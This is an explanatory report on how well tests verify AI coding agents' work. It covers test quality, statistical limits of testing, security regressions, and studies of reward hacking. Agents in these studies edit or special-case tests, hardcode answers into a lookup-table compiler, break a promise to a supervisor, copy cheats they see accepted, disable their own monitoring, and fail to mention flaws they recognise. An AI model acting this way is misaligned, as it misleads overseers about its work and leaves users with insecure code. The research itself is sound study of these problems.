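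Leith scored individual tests in four ways. First, he reverted the code change that was added with each test and checked whether the test then failed. He also planted faults in the lines the change had touched and, separately, in any code the test was estimated to exercise. Finally, AI agents graded each test's design on seven points, including whether it checked what its name and comments described. Leith confirmed the most serious flaws by hand.

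| Measure | Extractor (Claude) | Django (people) | Pandas (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that failed when the change was undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Planted faults caught, in changed lines | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Planted faults caught, in code the test exercises | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical design flaw | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

"No weaker" here allows for a small statistical margin. On the first measure, for example, Leith was 95% confident that Claude's tests were at most 3.3 percentage points worse than Django's. He found broadly similar results for Claude's tests in two large open-source projects, Quay and AWX, although he knew less about how much people had revised those tests. Claude's tests have improved recently. In Quay, 10.3% of the tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had a critical flaw, compared with 3.7% of those by later models.

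For Claude and Python, then, it is no longer fair to say that AI-written tests are worse than human ones, but human tests miss a lot too. When Leith planted faults throughout the code and ran whole test suites, Extractor's suite caught 58.8% and the suite for a similar-sized part of Django caught 58.3%, so each missed about two in five. Some of the missed faults may have been harmless, and nobody has a reliable way to convert these percentages into a number of real bugs.

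Some tests check much less than they appear to. One of Claude's tests for Extractor was meant to show that an exact match takes priority over a partial one. The test data contained only one item, so both kinds of match found it. Leith deleted the exact-match code and the test still passed. A Django test written by people had a similar flaw, because its check for a warning message could never run.

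Leith's methods also do not address wrong expected answers. Undoing a change and planting faults both treat the current code as correct, so a test that records a bug as correct behaviour can score perfectly, as the extra `may_download` test that expects yes would. Undoing the change is also an easy check to pass for a test of a new function, because the function is removed and the test cannot run. The design review compares a test with its name and comments, but in Extractor the same agent had written those too, from the same reading of the request. Scoring existing tests one by one cannot show which tests are missing, and none of the four methods specifically covered security.

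### How much a long run of successes can prove

Suppose the company had a perfect oracle, a way to know for certain whether each result was right. Its testers could then run a random sample of requests from real use through the new version and estimate the failure rate f, the probability that a request goes wrong.

If requests fail independently, the chance that n requests all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which a clean record that long would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

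(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small f, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so the bound is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests fail. Getting below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. The earlier figure of 30,000 changes for evaluating an agent came from the same arithmetic, but here n counts repeated runs of a single version of the software. A service with a million downloads a day would still have 100 failures a day at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

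In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli also noted that somebody has to judge whether each output is right, which can take longer than running the program.

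*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the testers know nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. Finding and fixing bugs brings diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. In data the paper cites from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

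Their point about fixes applies directly to coding agents. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so a long clean record before a change doesn't carry over to the new version. Unless testers have other good reasons to believe the change did no harm, they can regain confidence only by running the new version for a long time. If an agent makes 1,000 changes and each new version needs 30,000 clean runs, the total is 30 million runs.

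A computer doing 1,000 runs per second can now finish 30 million runs in a little over eight hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They also rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. But they wrote that when the number of runs is no longer the obstacle, other doubts matter more, such as whether the oracle can be trusted.

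The previous version of the software can serve as an oracle for behaviour that a change is supposed to leave alone. The company can send the same requests to both versions and investigate every difference. This is a good way to catch regressions, but it can't show whether new behaviour is right, and it will miss any bug that both versions share.

### An attacker chooses the inputs

The 3/n bound holds only if the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the software will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed this condition, arguing that a program has no single reliability because its failure rate depends on how people use it, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another.

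An attacker can choose which requests to send, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence of security. In the file-sharing service, `may_download` wrongly allows requests from people who are not on the list for a file with sharing on. Suppose that only one in a million ordinary requests is of this kind. If the testers sample 30,000 ordinary requests, there is a 97% chance that they will see none of these. They would then report, correctly, that fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests fail. But an attacker who discovers the bug can send only failing requests, so the failure rate for that attacker is 100%.

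Adding past attacks to the test suite would help against attackers who repeat them, but other attackers will look for inputs the testers didn't try. They can keep trying, and one success may be enough. The rarity of inputs that violate a security property therefore offers little protection if an attacker can find one.

Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes just two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 585,000 years.

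## What happens when passing the tests becomes the agent's goal?

A coding agent usually runs the tests, reads the failures, edits the code and repeats this until all the tests pass. The tests therefore determine when the agent stops as well as measure its work, so any gap in them gives it a way to finish without doing the job.

The function `may_download` shows how large such gaps can be. Its result depends on three yes-or-no facts: whether the user owns the file, whether sharing is on, and whether the user is on the list. These facts combine in eight ways, and a program can return yes or no for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible behaviours. The agent's three tests fix the result for three combinations and leave five open, so 2⁵ = 32 behaviours pass every test, but only one of them follows the company's rule. With ten such facts there would be 1,024 combinations, and 100 tests would still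 let 2⁹²⁴ behaviours pass.

An agent chooses among programs that pass the tests using the request and what it has learned from a great deal of ordinary code about what programmers usually want. But if the right program is hard to write and a wrong one that passes is easy, an agent that works until the tests pass is more likely to end up with the wrong one.

Training can add to this pressure. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding tasks, the grader often just runs tests. Exploiting flaws in the grading to earn a high score is called reward hacking.

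### Visible tests and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far passing the tests can diverge from meeting the specification. It has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. A second, hidden set tests the same features in combination, without adding requirements. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

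One task is to build a database. The visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test may combine all three in one query. Agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't pass information to each other. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the program. For the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, though (R² = 0.21).

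In the most extreme case described, an agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

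Deliberate tricks like this were rare. Most of the gap came from features that didn't work together and from missed edge cases, so "reward hacking" is a harsh name for much of it. Some of the hidden tests were also harder. But the owner of a codebase would see the same passing tests whether the agent had used a trick or made a mistake.

Human supervision did not close the gap entirely. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler had already passed an established suite of more than 900 test programs. It scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from the compiler accepting invalid programs that it should have rejected, which the established suite did not test because it contained only valid programs.

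### Tests that no correct program can pass

A gap between two test scores doesn't show whether an agent knew it was taking a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes shortcuts easier to identify by altering the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the specification. If the right answer to a problem is 2, for example, the altered test requires 3. Agents were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so an agent that passed had almost certainly broken the rules. Some agents edited the tests anyway. Others added a special case to their code that returned the wrong answer only for the test's input.

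GPT-5 cheated on 54% of SWE-bench tasks altered to include two contradictory tests, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. When a single test was instead altered to expect a wrong answer, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. These models are more than a year old.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Each model made 120 attempts.

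| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0 of 120 |

In 97% of the cheating attempts, the model's written reasoning mentioned that the test and the specification disagreed. The instructions partly caused this behaviour, because they told the agent to follow the specification but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, without stating which took priority. Kimi K3 usually chose to pass the tests and told the user so, so a reviewer could correct the choice. Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained the conflict.

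A model that scores zero in this table may still cheat under other conditions. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the Claude 5.5 models ImpossibleBench's short problems, each with one wrong expected answer. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 43% of them, Opus 5.5 on 5.6% and Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three, on 3.3%. The tasks and the instructions both differed from Ozer and Nti's, so it is unclear which raised Sonnet's rate from 0% to 43%.

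Checks other than tests are also at risk. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents on routine coding tasks had weakened its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### How training can turn a model toward its grader

A model that aims to do what its user intends and one that aims for a high score behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research changed what models believed about the grader to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the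 reverse. If the copies then behave differently, each favouring what it learned the grader rewards, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. The team compared an early and a late version of o3 from a single training run that included no safety training:

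| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was very honest when it believed honesty would score well. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless style questions, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little over training, so the models had not just become more responsive to the documents in general.

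Højmark and colleagues also examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until it learned to tamper with the tests. On short Python tasks, it shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The invented documents never mentioned test tampering, which suggests the model had learned something broader than test tampering alone.

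This is evidence that training on a grader can strengthen a model's orientation to the grader, but it doesn't show how strong it is in current commercial models. The main result comes from one training run of a 2025 model, mostly on short tasks, and released models also go through safety training.

### One accepted shortcut in a team of agents

Companies increasingly have many agents working on the same code, where each can see which of the others' shortcuts were accepted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, committing to the methods and predictions in advance. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems, each with one wrong test. Their instructions forbade special-casing the test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. In most experiments, they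 could also read a shared file of their teammates' code, with each entry marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat and 4% among those that saw only honest work. Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but the other OpenAI models that Vaid tested also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

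Agents can start cheating without seeing an example of it. When 68 agents working alone read an extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents working in teams with an empty file cheated.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. The rejected code still showed them a way to pass. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings from honest agents and 30% without them. But in another experiment, where a cheat was already marked as accepted in the file, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

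Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they learned to trick the testing software, then gave their code to other models as examples. After seeing ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the trick in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models were the ones that copied, and Vaid suggests that the ranking of models may depend on the setting. The two studies used different tricks and model versions, so neither gives a company good reason to treat one supplier's models as immune.

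A shared codebase resembles Vaid's file because everything merged into it has been accepted. If one agent special-cases a test and the change is merged, every later agent that reads that code sees what looks like an approved way to pass the test.

Starting each task with a fresh agent may help a little. When agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. But a fresh agent in a real codebase would still read the merged code, including any cheats in it.

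Agents should have fewer occasions to cheat in real projects than in these experiments, because they can usually pass a real project's tests honestly. In the experiments, every problem had a test that no correct program could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### How much do hidden tests, clear instructions and better training help?

Restricting access to the tests and letting agents ask for human help can each greatly reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved more of their performance than hiding the tests did. It prevented agents from editing the tests, but not from writing code that special-cased them. Letting agents stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%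 and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Clear instructions can reduce cheating even more. A stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of ImpossibleBench problems from 92% to 1%. In Ghosh's study, adding one sentence that told Claude Sonnet 5.5 not to special-case tests reduced its cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 1. When Ozer and Nti told their seven models that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, none cheated in 280 attempts.

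But someone can write such an instruction only if they foresee the conflict. Agents can also break clear rules. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against special-casing, and most still broke it after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

Hidden tests also take work, because somebody must write them from the specification and keep them hidden. If an agent keeps revising its code in response to detailed reports of hidden test failures, those tests gradually become another target. Adding more visible tests can't reliably replace hidden ones. When SpecBench showed agents tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

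The best evidence for better training comes from ordinary benchmark tasks, which an agent can solve honestly. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had AI judges look for deliberate cheating in successful attempts. A common method was to find the official solution in the project's saved history. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, the share of passed tasks with confirmed cheating rose and then fell sharply:

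| Company | Earlier model | Mid-2026 model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. So a more honest model can look less capable on a benchmark. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 cheated on 67% and Fable 5.1 on 11%, so the drop in cheating isn't just a result of comparing different tasks.

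Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same software and network access, so they treat these figures as descriptive and don't attribute the fall to training alone. Still, the fall is large enough to show that more capable models don't inevitably cheat often. The figures don't show whether the newer models are better aimed at what the user intends or have learned to avoid this kind of cheating because it scores badly. The difference would matter most when a model predicted that nobody would check its work.

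## Why do security properties get lost while features keep working?

An agent that follows its instructions and never games a test can still remove a protection, because the tests it honestly passes mostly describe features. Suppose the file-sharing service also stores private documents that only their owners may open. One function handles this:

```python
def open_document(user, doc_id):
    doc = storage.get(doc_id)
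    if user != doc.owner:
        raise Forbidden()
    return to_pdf(doc)
```

Customers ask for a way to print a document with wide margins. Printing needs the same PDF as opening, so the agent refactors the code. It moves the shared work into a new function, `load_pdf`, and calls it from both places:

```python
def load_pdf(doc_id):
    return to_pdf(storage.get(doc_id))

def open_document(user, doc_id):
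    if user != storage.get(doc_id).owner:
        raise Forbidden()
    return load_pdf(doc_id)

def print_document(user, doc_id):
    return add_margins(load_pdf(doc_id))
```

Opening a document works exactly as before, but printing has no ownership check. The tests don't reveal this:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Alice opens her own document | passes |
| Bob tries to open Alice's document, and the service refuses | passes |
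| Alice prints her own document and gets wide margins | passes |
| Bob tries to print Alice's document | nobody wrote this test |

The test suite includes a security test, but it still passes because it uses the old route to the document. If the web address for printing contains the document's number, Bob can read Alice's document by replacing his document's number with hers.

### What makes these properties easy to lose

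A feature needs only one route that works, while the security property requires that no route give a user the contents of a document that the user does not own. Adding a route for printing does not stop users from opening documents, but any new route can break the security property.

The code that enforces the property may also be far from the code the agent is changing. Here the check was a few lines away, but in a large codebase it could be in another folder. The agent could have put the check inside `load_pdf`, where it would also have protected printing and any route added later. That isn't always possible, because something like a nightly backup job might need the same function and have no user to check.

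Finally, nobody had written the rule down. The person who requested printing didn't mention ownership because they took it for granted. The old code shows that only owners may open a document, but it doesn't show whether the company wants the same rule for printing. Perhaps support staff are supposed to print documents for customers. The agent has to guess, and the tests will pass whichever rule it chooses.

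### Leaks that no single run can show

One run is enough to expose the missing ownership check, if somebody thinks to try it, but some leaks show up only when somebody compares two runs. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the web framework Django. (Vibe coding means telling an agent what you want and accepting its code with little review.) Claude 4 Sonnet had to write the function that compares a typed password with the stored one.

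This comparison is deliberately slow, so an unusually quick refusal can reveal something about an account. Django therefore runs a dummy comparison when it has no real one to make. The agent's function skipped the dummy comparison for accounts without a usable password and returned at once. It still refused every login it should have, but an attacker who timed the refusals could tell some real usernames from invented ones and then target the real users with spam or phishing.

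Suppose a service takes 2 milliseconds to refuse a request for one of these real accounts and 80 to refuse one for an invented name. Both refusals are correct, but the difference in timing lets an attacker tell the real account from the invented one. If every refusal took the same time, whether 2 milliseconds or 80, the timing would reveal nothing.

Clarkson and Schneider coined the term "hyperproperties" in 2008 for properties that relate several runs of a program, though research on such properties began long before (Finkbeiner, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, 2025). *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) summarises Clarkson and Schneider's definitions. A trace is the sequence of states a program goes through in one run, and T is the set of all traces the program can produce. An ordinary property is a set P of acceptable traces, and a program satisfies it if T ⊆ P, so each run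 can be judged by itself. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable sets of traces, and a program satisfies it if T ∈ H.

The login example shows why ordinary properties are not enough. Suppose that some list P of acceptable runs captured the rule that refusal times must reveal nothing:

1. A service that always takes 2 milliseconds is safe, so P must include a 2-millisecond refusal for a real account.
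2. A service that always takes 80 milliseconds is safe too, so P must include an 80-millisecond refusal for an invented name.
3. The leaky service produces only these two kinds of run. Both are in P, so the leaky service satisfies P.

No such list can therefore exist. The rule has to compare runs, as in the property called noninterference:

for all t₁ and t₂ in T, if in(t₁) = in(t₂), then out(t₁) = out(t₂).

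Here in(t) is everything the attacker supplies and out(t) is everything the attacker can observe, including the time taken. If the attacker enters the same name and password in two runs, the results must look the same even if the account exists in only one of them.

A tester can look for violations by running the program twice. Verification tools do something similar when they combine a program with a copy of itself, which *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) calls self-composition. But the tester has to know which two runs to compare and what to measure. A test that compares only the program's outputs will miss a difference in timing.

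Randomness makes the problem harder, because a program that adds random delays can show an attacker different response times even when nothing leaks. A suitable property for such programs is generalised noninterference, which requires that anything an attacker observes with one secret could also have happened with another. If a tester sees an 80-millisecond refusal for an invented name but never for a real account, that doesn't prove a violation, because a real account might still produce one in a later run.

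### A correct change can still destroy security

Compilers, which turn source code into instructions for a machine, provide the clearest examples of security loss without any functional error. Suppose a function uses a secret key and then erases it:

```c
void encrypt_message() {
    int key = read_key();
    /* ... use the key ... */
    key = 0;   /* erase it from memory */
}
```

Nothing reads `key` after the last line, so an optimizing compiler may delete that line to make the program faster. The function still produces the same result, but the key stays in memory, where an attacker who exploits a flaw elsewhere in the program might find it. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D’Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) points out that researchers had formally proved this optimization correct.

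The proofs are valid, but they describe the program's variables, not the machine's memory. In the mathematical model, `key` stops existing when the function ends, but in a real computer its value stays in memory until something overwrites it.

Whether two programs behave the same depends on what an observer can see. D'Silva and colleagues compare a program that sets x to 5 and y to x + 1 with one that sets x to 3 and y to x + 3. Both end with y = 6, so an observer must see x to tell them apart. Functional tests usually check values like y, while an attacker may find a way to see values like x.

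Correct optimizations can remove other protections. A C program might calculate how many bytes it needs for n items and stop if the result is smaller than n, which would mean the number had overflowed. The C standard does not define what happens when a signed number overflows, so the compiler may assume that it never does and delete the check as unnecessary. Similarly, if a programmer gives two branches the same amount of arithmetic so that their timing won't reveal which one ran, the compiler may simplify the arithmetic in one branch and bring back the timing difference.

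Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed that security can also be much harder to check than correctness. An algorithm can verify in polynomial time, which is usually practical, that removing unused assignments has kept a program correct, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether the removal has added a leak. For several other optimizations, Deng and Namjoshi proved that a correct transformation is also secure. They designed a cautious algorithm that removes only the assignments it can show are safe to remove.

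Compiler developers and programmers also disagree about who is responsible for security. According to *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu et al., 2023), compiler developers expect programmers to know the language's rules, while programmers may wrongly assume the compiler will preserve their protections.

A coding agent that tidies or speeds up code has less assurance than these compilers, because it relies on a test suite rather than a proof. The line `key = 0` looks like leftover code, but an agent that deleted it would make the same mistake as the compiler, and every functional test would still pass.

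### How often is working code insecure?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues built the SusVibes benchmark to measure this. They searched ten years of open-source history for fixes to known vulnerabilities in Python projects and turned 186 of them into tasks. For each task, they took the version just before the fix and removed the feature that contained the flaw. An AI agent then wrote a request for that feature without mentioning security. The agent under test gets the request and the rest of the codebase, which averages 236,000 lines.

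The researchers grade the result using tests written by the projects' own programmers. Some tests check that the feature works, and others, most of which came with the original fix, check for the known flaw. The researchers inspected the security tests by hand and revised those that would have rejected a different but equally secure solution. A solution counts as secure only if it also works.

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, later ran newer models on SusVibes. These are results from both papers, without added safeguards:

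| Model and harness | Tasks with working code | Tasks with working and secure code | Working solutions that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, OpenHands | 50.5% | 10.8% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenCode | 81.7% | 22.0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenCode | 91.9% | 19.4% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | 93.0% | 28.5% | 69% |

GPT-5.4 wrote working code for 173 of the 186 tasks, but only 53 of those solutions were secure. An owner who accepted every working solution would have accepted 120 with a known type of flaw.

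Functional ability has improved much more than security in these results. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced far more working solutions than Claude 4 Sonnet, but the same share of each model's working solutions was insecure. The table has no model from autumn 2026, and results also depend on the harness. In Claude Code, GPT-5.4's code worked on only 59.1% of tasks and was secure on 14.5%.

The percentages are much higher if you count individual tests. In OpenCode, GPT-5.4 passed on average 87.0% of each task's functional tests and 82.9% of its security tests. But an attacker needs only one vulnerability, so the share of tasks solved securely matters more to the owner.

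Agents probably don't lose security properties only because they forget about security in general. Zhao, Wang and colleagues had already included a general security reminder in the prompt. Even telling Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid raised its share of secure solutions only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

These scores do not show that agents write less secure code than people. SusVibes contains only features that a human programmer first implemented with a vulnerability, so humans' first attempts score 0% by design. GPT-5.4 avoided the original vulnerability in 53 cases, although it may have seen some of the published fixes during training.

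A simple calculation shows how much this selection matters. Suppose people write a security flaw into 2% of all features, and an agent repeats the flaw in 69% of those cases. The repeated flaws would affect about 1.4% of all features. The agent would then do worse than people overall only if it also introduced flaws in more than about 0.6% of the features that people got right. SusVibes has no tasks based on those features, so it can't show whether agents exceed that rate.

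### Agents copy flaws from the code around them

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether insecure code makes an agent's next contribution less secure. Agents did the same task in two versions of a codebase that differed only in the security of similar code elsewhere, so a consistent difference in the results must come from that code.

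In one experiment, agents were given 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects. Each task was to fill in a missing piece of code where the original once had a memory error. In one task, another file contained similar code with a bounds check, which stops a program from accessing memory outside the space set aside for its data. GPT-5.6 Sol read that file and included a check in its own code. When the researchers removed the check from the other file, the agent wrote its code without one.

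All five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. The share of implementations that compiled and withstood the known attack fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%, and the smallest drop was 25 points.

The effect was much smaller when agents didn't need to use the existing code. In a second experiment, three models each wrote 96 small web applications in a folder that already contained unrelated applications. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new ones that were correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no existing applications, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. Agents mainly repeated flaws relevant to their task, and irrelevant flaws in the existing applications had little consistent effect.

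The agents could often spot the flaws they had copied. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable C and C++ code written by three models and asked each model whether its code contained any bugs. The models identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of cases on average. When the researchers separately asked each model why it had written the code that way, 76.5% of the answers cited similar, equally vulnerable code elsewhere in the project.

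Yet the agents had rarely warned the user without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible vulnerability in its final message in 11.8% of vulnerable cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

A model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but the main result doesn't depend on that account, because the researchers changed the surrounding code themselves. The recognition rate needs more caution because the researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so we don't know how often the models would have reported the same bug in secure code. Asking about bugs may also have prompted the models to look for problems they would not otherwise have considered.

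Sun and colleagues warn that copied flaws could become templates for more flaws, making a codebase steadily less secure. Their experiments cover only one step of this process, but a rough calculation suggests how far it might go. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 9% of attempts when the surrounding code was secure and in 58% when it was insecure. If its failure rate rises linearly with the share of similar code that is insecure, x, then new code is insecure with probability 0.09 + 0.49x. The share would stop growing when x = 0.09 + 0.49x, or x ≈ 18%.

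On these assumptions, copying would double the share of insecure code from 9% to 18%, but insecure code would not spread to the whole codebase. The true figures could be very different, because the 9% comes from places where people had already made a mistake, and agents in a real project would not weigh all similar code equally.

The same mechanism can also help, because agents tend to copy the right checks when the surrounding code has them. In the file-sharing service, an agent that adds a third route to the private documents might follow `open_document` and include the ownership check, or follow `print_document` and leave it out.

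### Repairs can undo earlier protections

Agents often fix security problems in the same kind of loop they use for failing tests, with a security checker in place of the test suite. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied whether these repairs break existing protections in code written in Terraform, a language for describing cloud infrastructure such as storage, networks and permissions. The security checker, Checkov, looked for problems such as unencrypted storage, and the model did up to five rounds of repairs.

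The loop raised the average share of security checks that passed from 73.2% in the first version to 83.4% after four repairs, though it fell to 82.6% after the fifth. But in 13.8% of the 5,968 runs, at least one check that had passed before a repair failed after it. On a stricter count, the figure was 3.3%.

The two counts differ because one check can apply to several parts of a system. Suppose two storage areas are encrypted, and a repair removes encryption from one. The broader count includes this loss of security as a regression, but the strict count leaves it out because the check still passes for the other area.

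But the broader count can include cases where nothing got worse, because a repair counts as a regression whenever a check passed somewhere before it and failed somewhere after it. If one storage area was encrypted and the other was not, a repair that changed neither would still count. Agyekum and Santos treat 3.3% as the more defensible estimate and 13.8% as an upper bound.

Large rewrites were the main warning sign of a regression. On the broader count, repairs with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for repairs without one. An automatic classifier attributed 79% of these cases to restructuring, in which the model lost settings while adding, removing or replacing whole parts of the system, though nobody checked the classifier's labels by hand. About 37% of the checks that a repair broke passed again after a later repair.

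The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, date from about December 2024, and they rewrote code in a fixed loop instead of working as agents. The percentages may therefore be weak evidence about current agents. The same mechanism also affects human programmers. Agyekum and Santos cite a study of 78 vulnerabilities at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that programmers had introduced while fixing other bugs.

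### Stopping one attack is not the same as fixing the flaw

The usual way to test an agent's fix for a vulnerability is to repeat the known attack. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed this test on 97.3% of tasks in SEC-bench, a benchmark of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined what such a score leaves out.

One SEC-bench task comes from mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler prepares a program, and its virtual machine runs it. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a list. In one case it used the wrong limit and left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine expected a list and read memory it should not have.

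The project's developers corrected the limit in the compiler. The agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point where the program crashed. That stopped the known attack, but a similar operation on a different type of data still read the wrong memory. With some harmless inputs, the program no longer crashed but silently used the wrong arguments.

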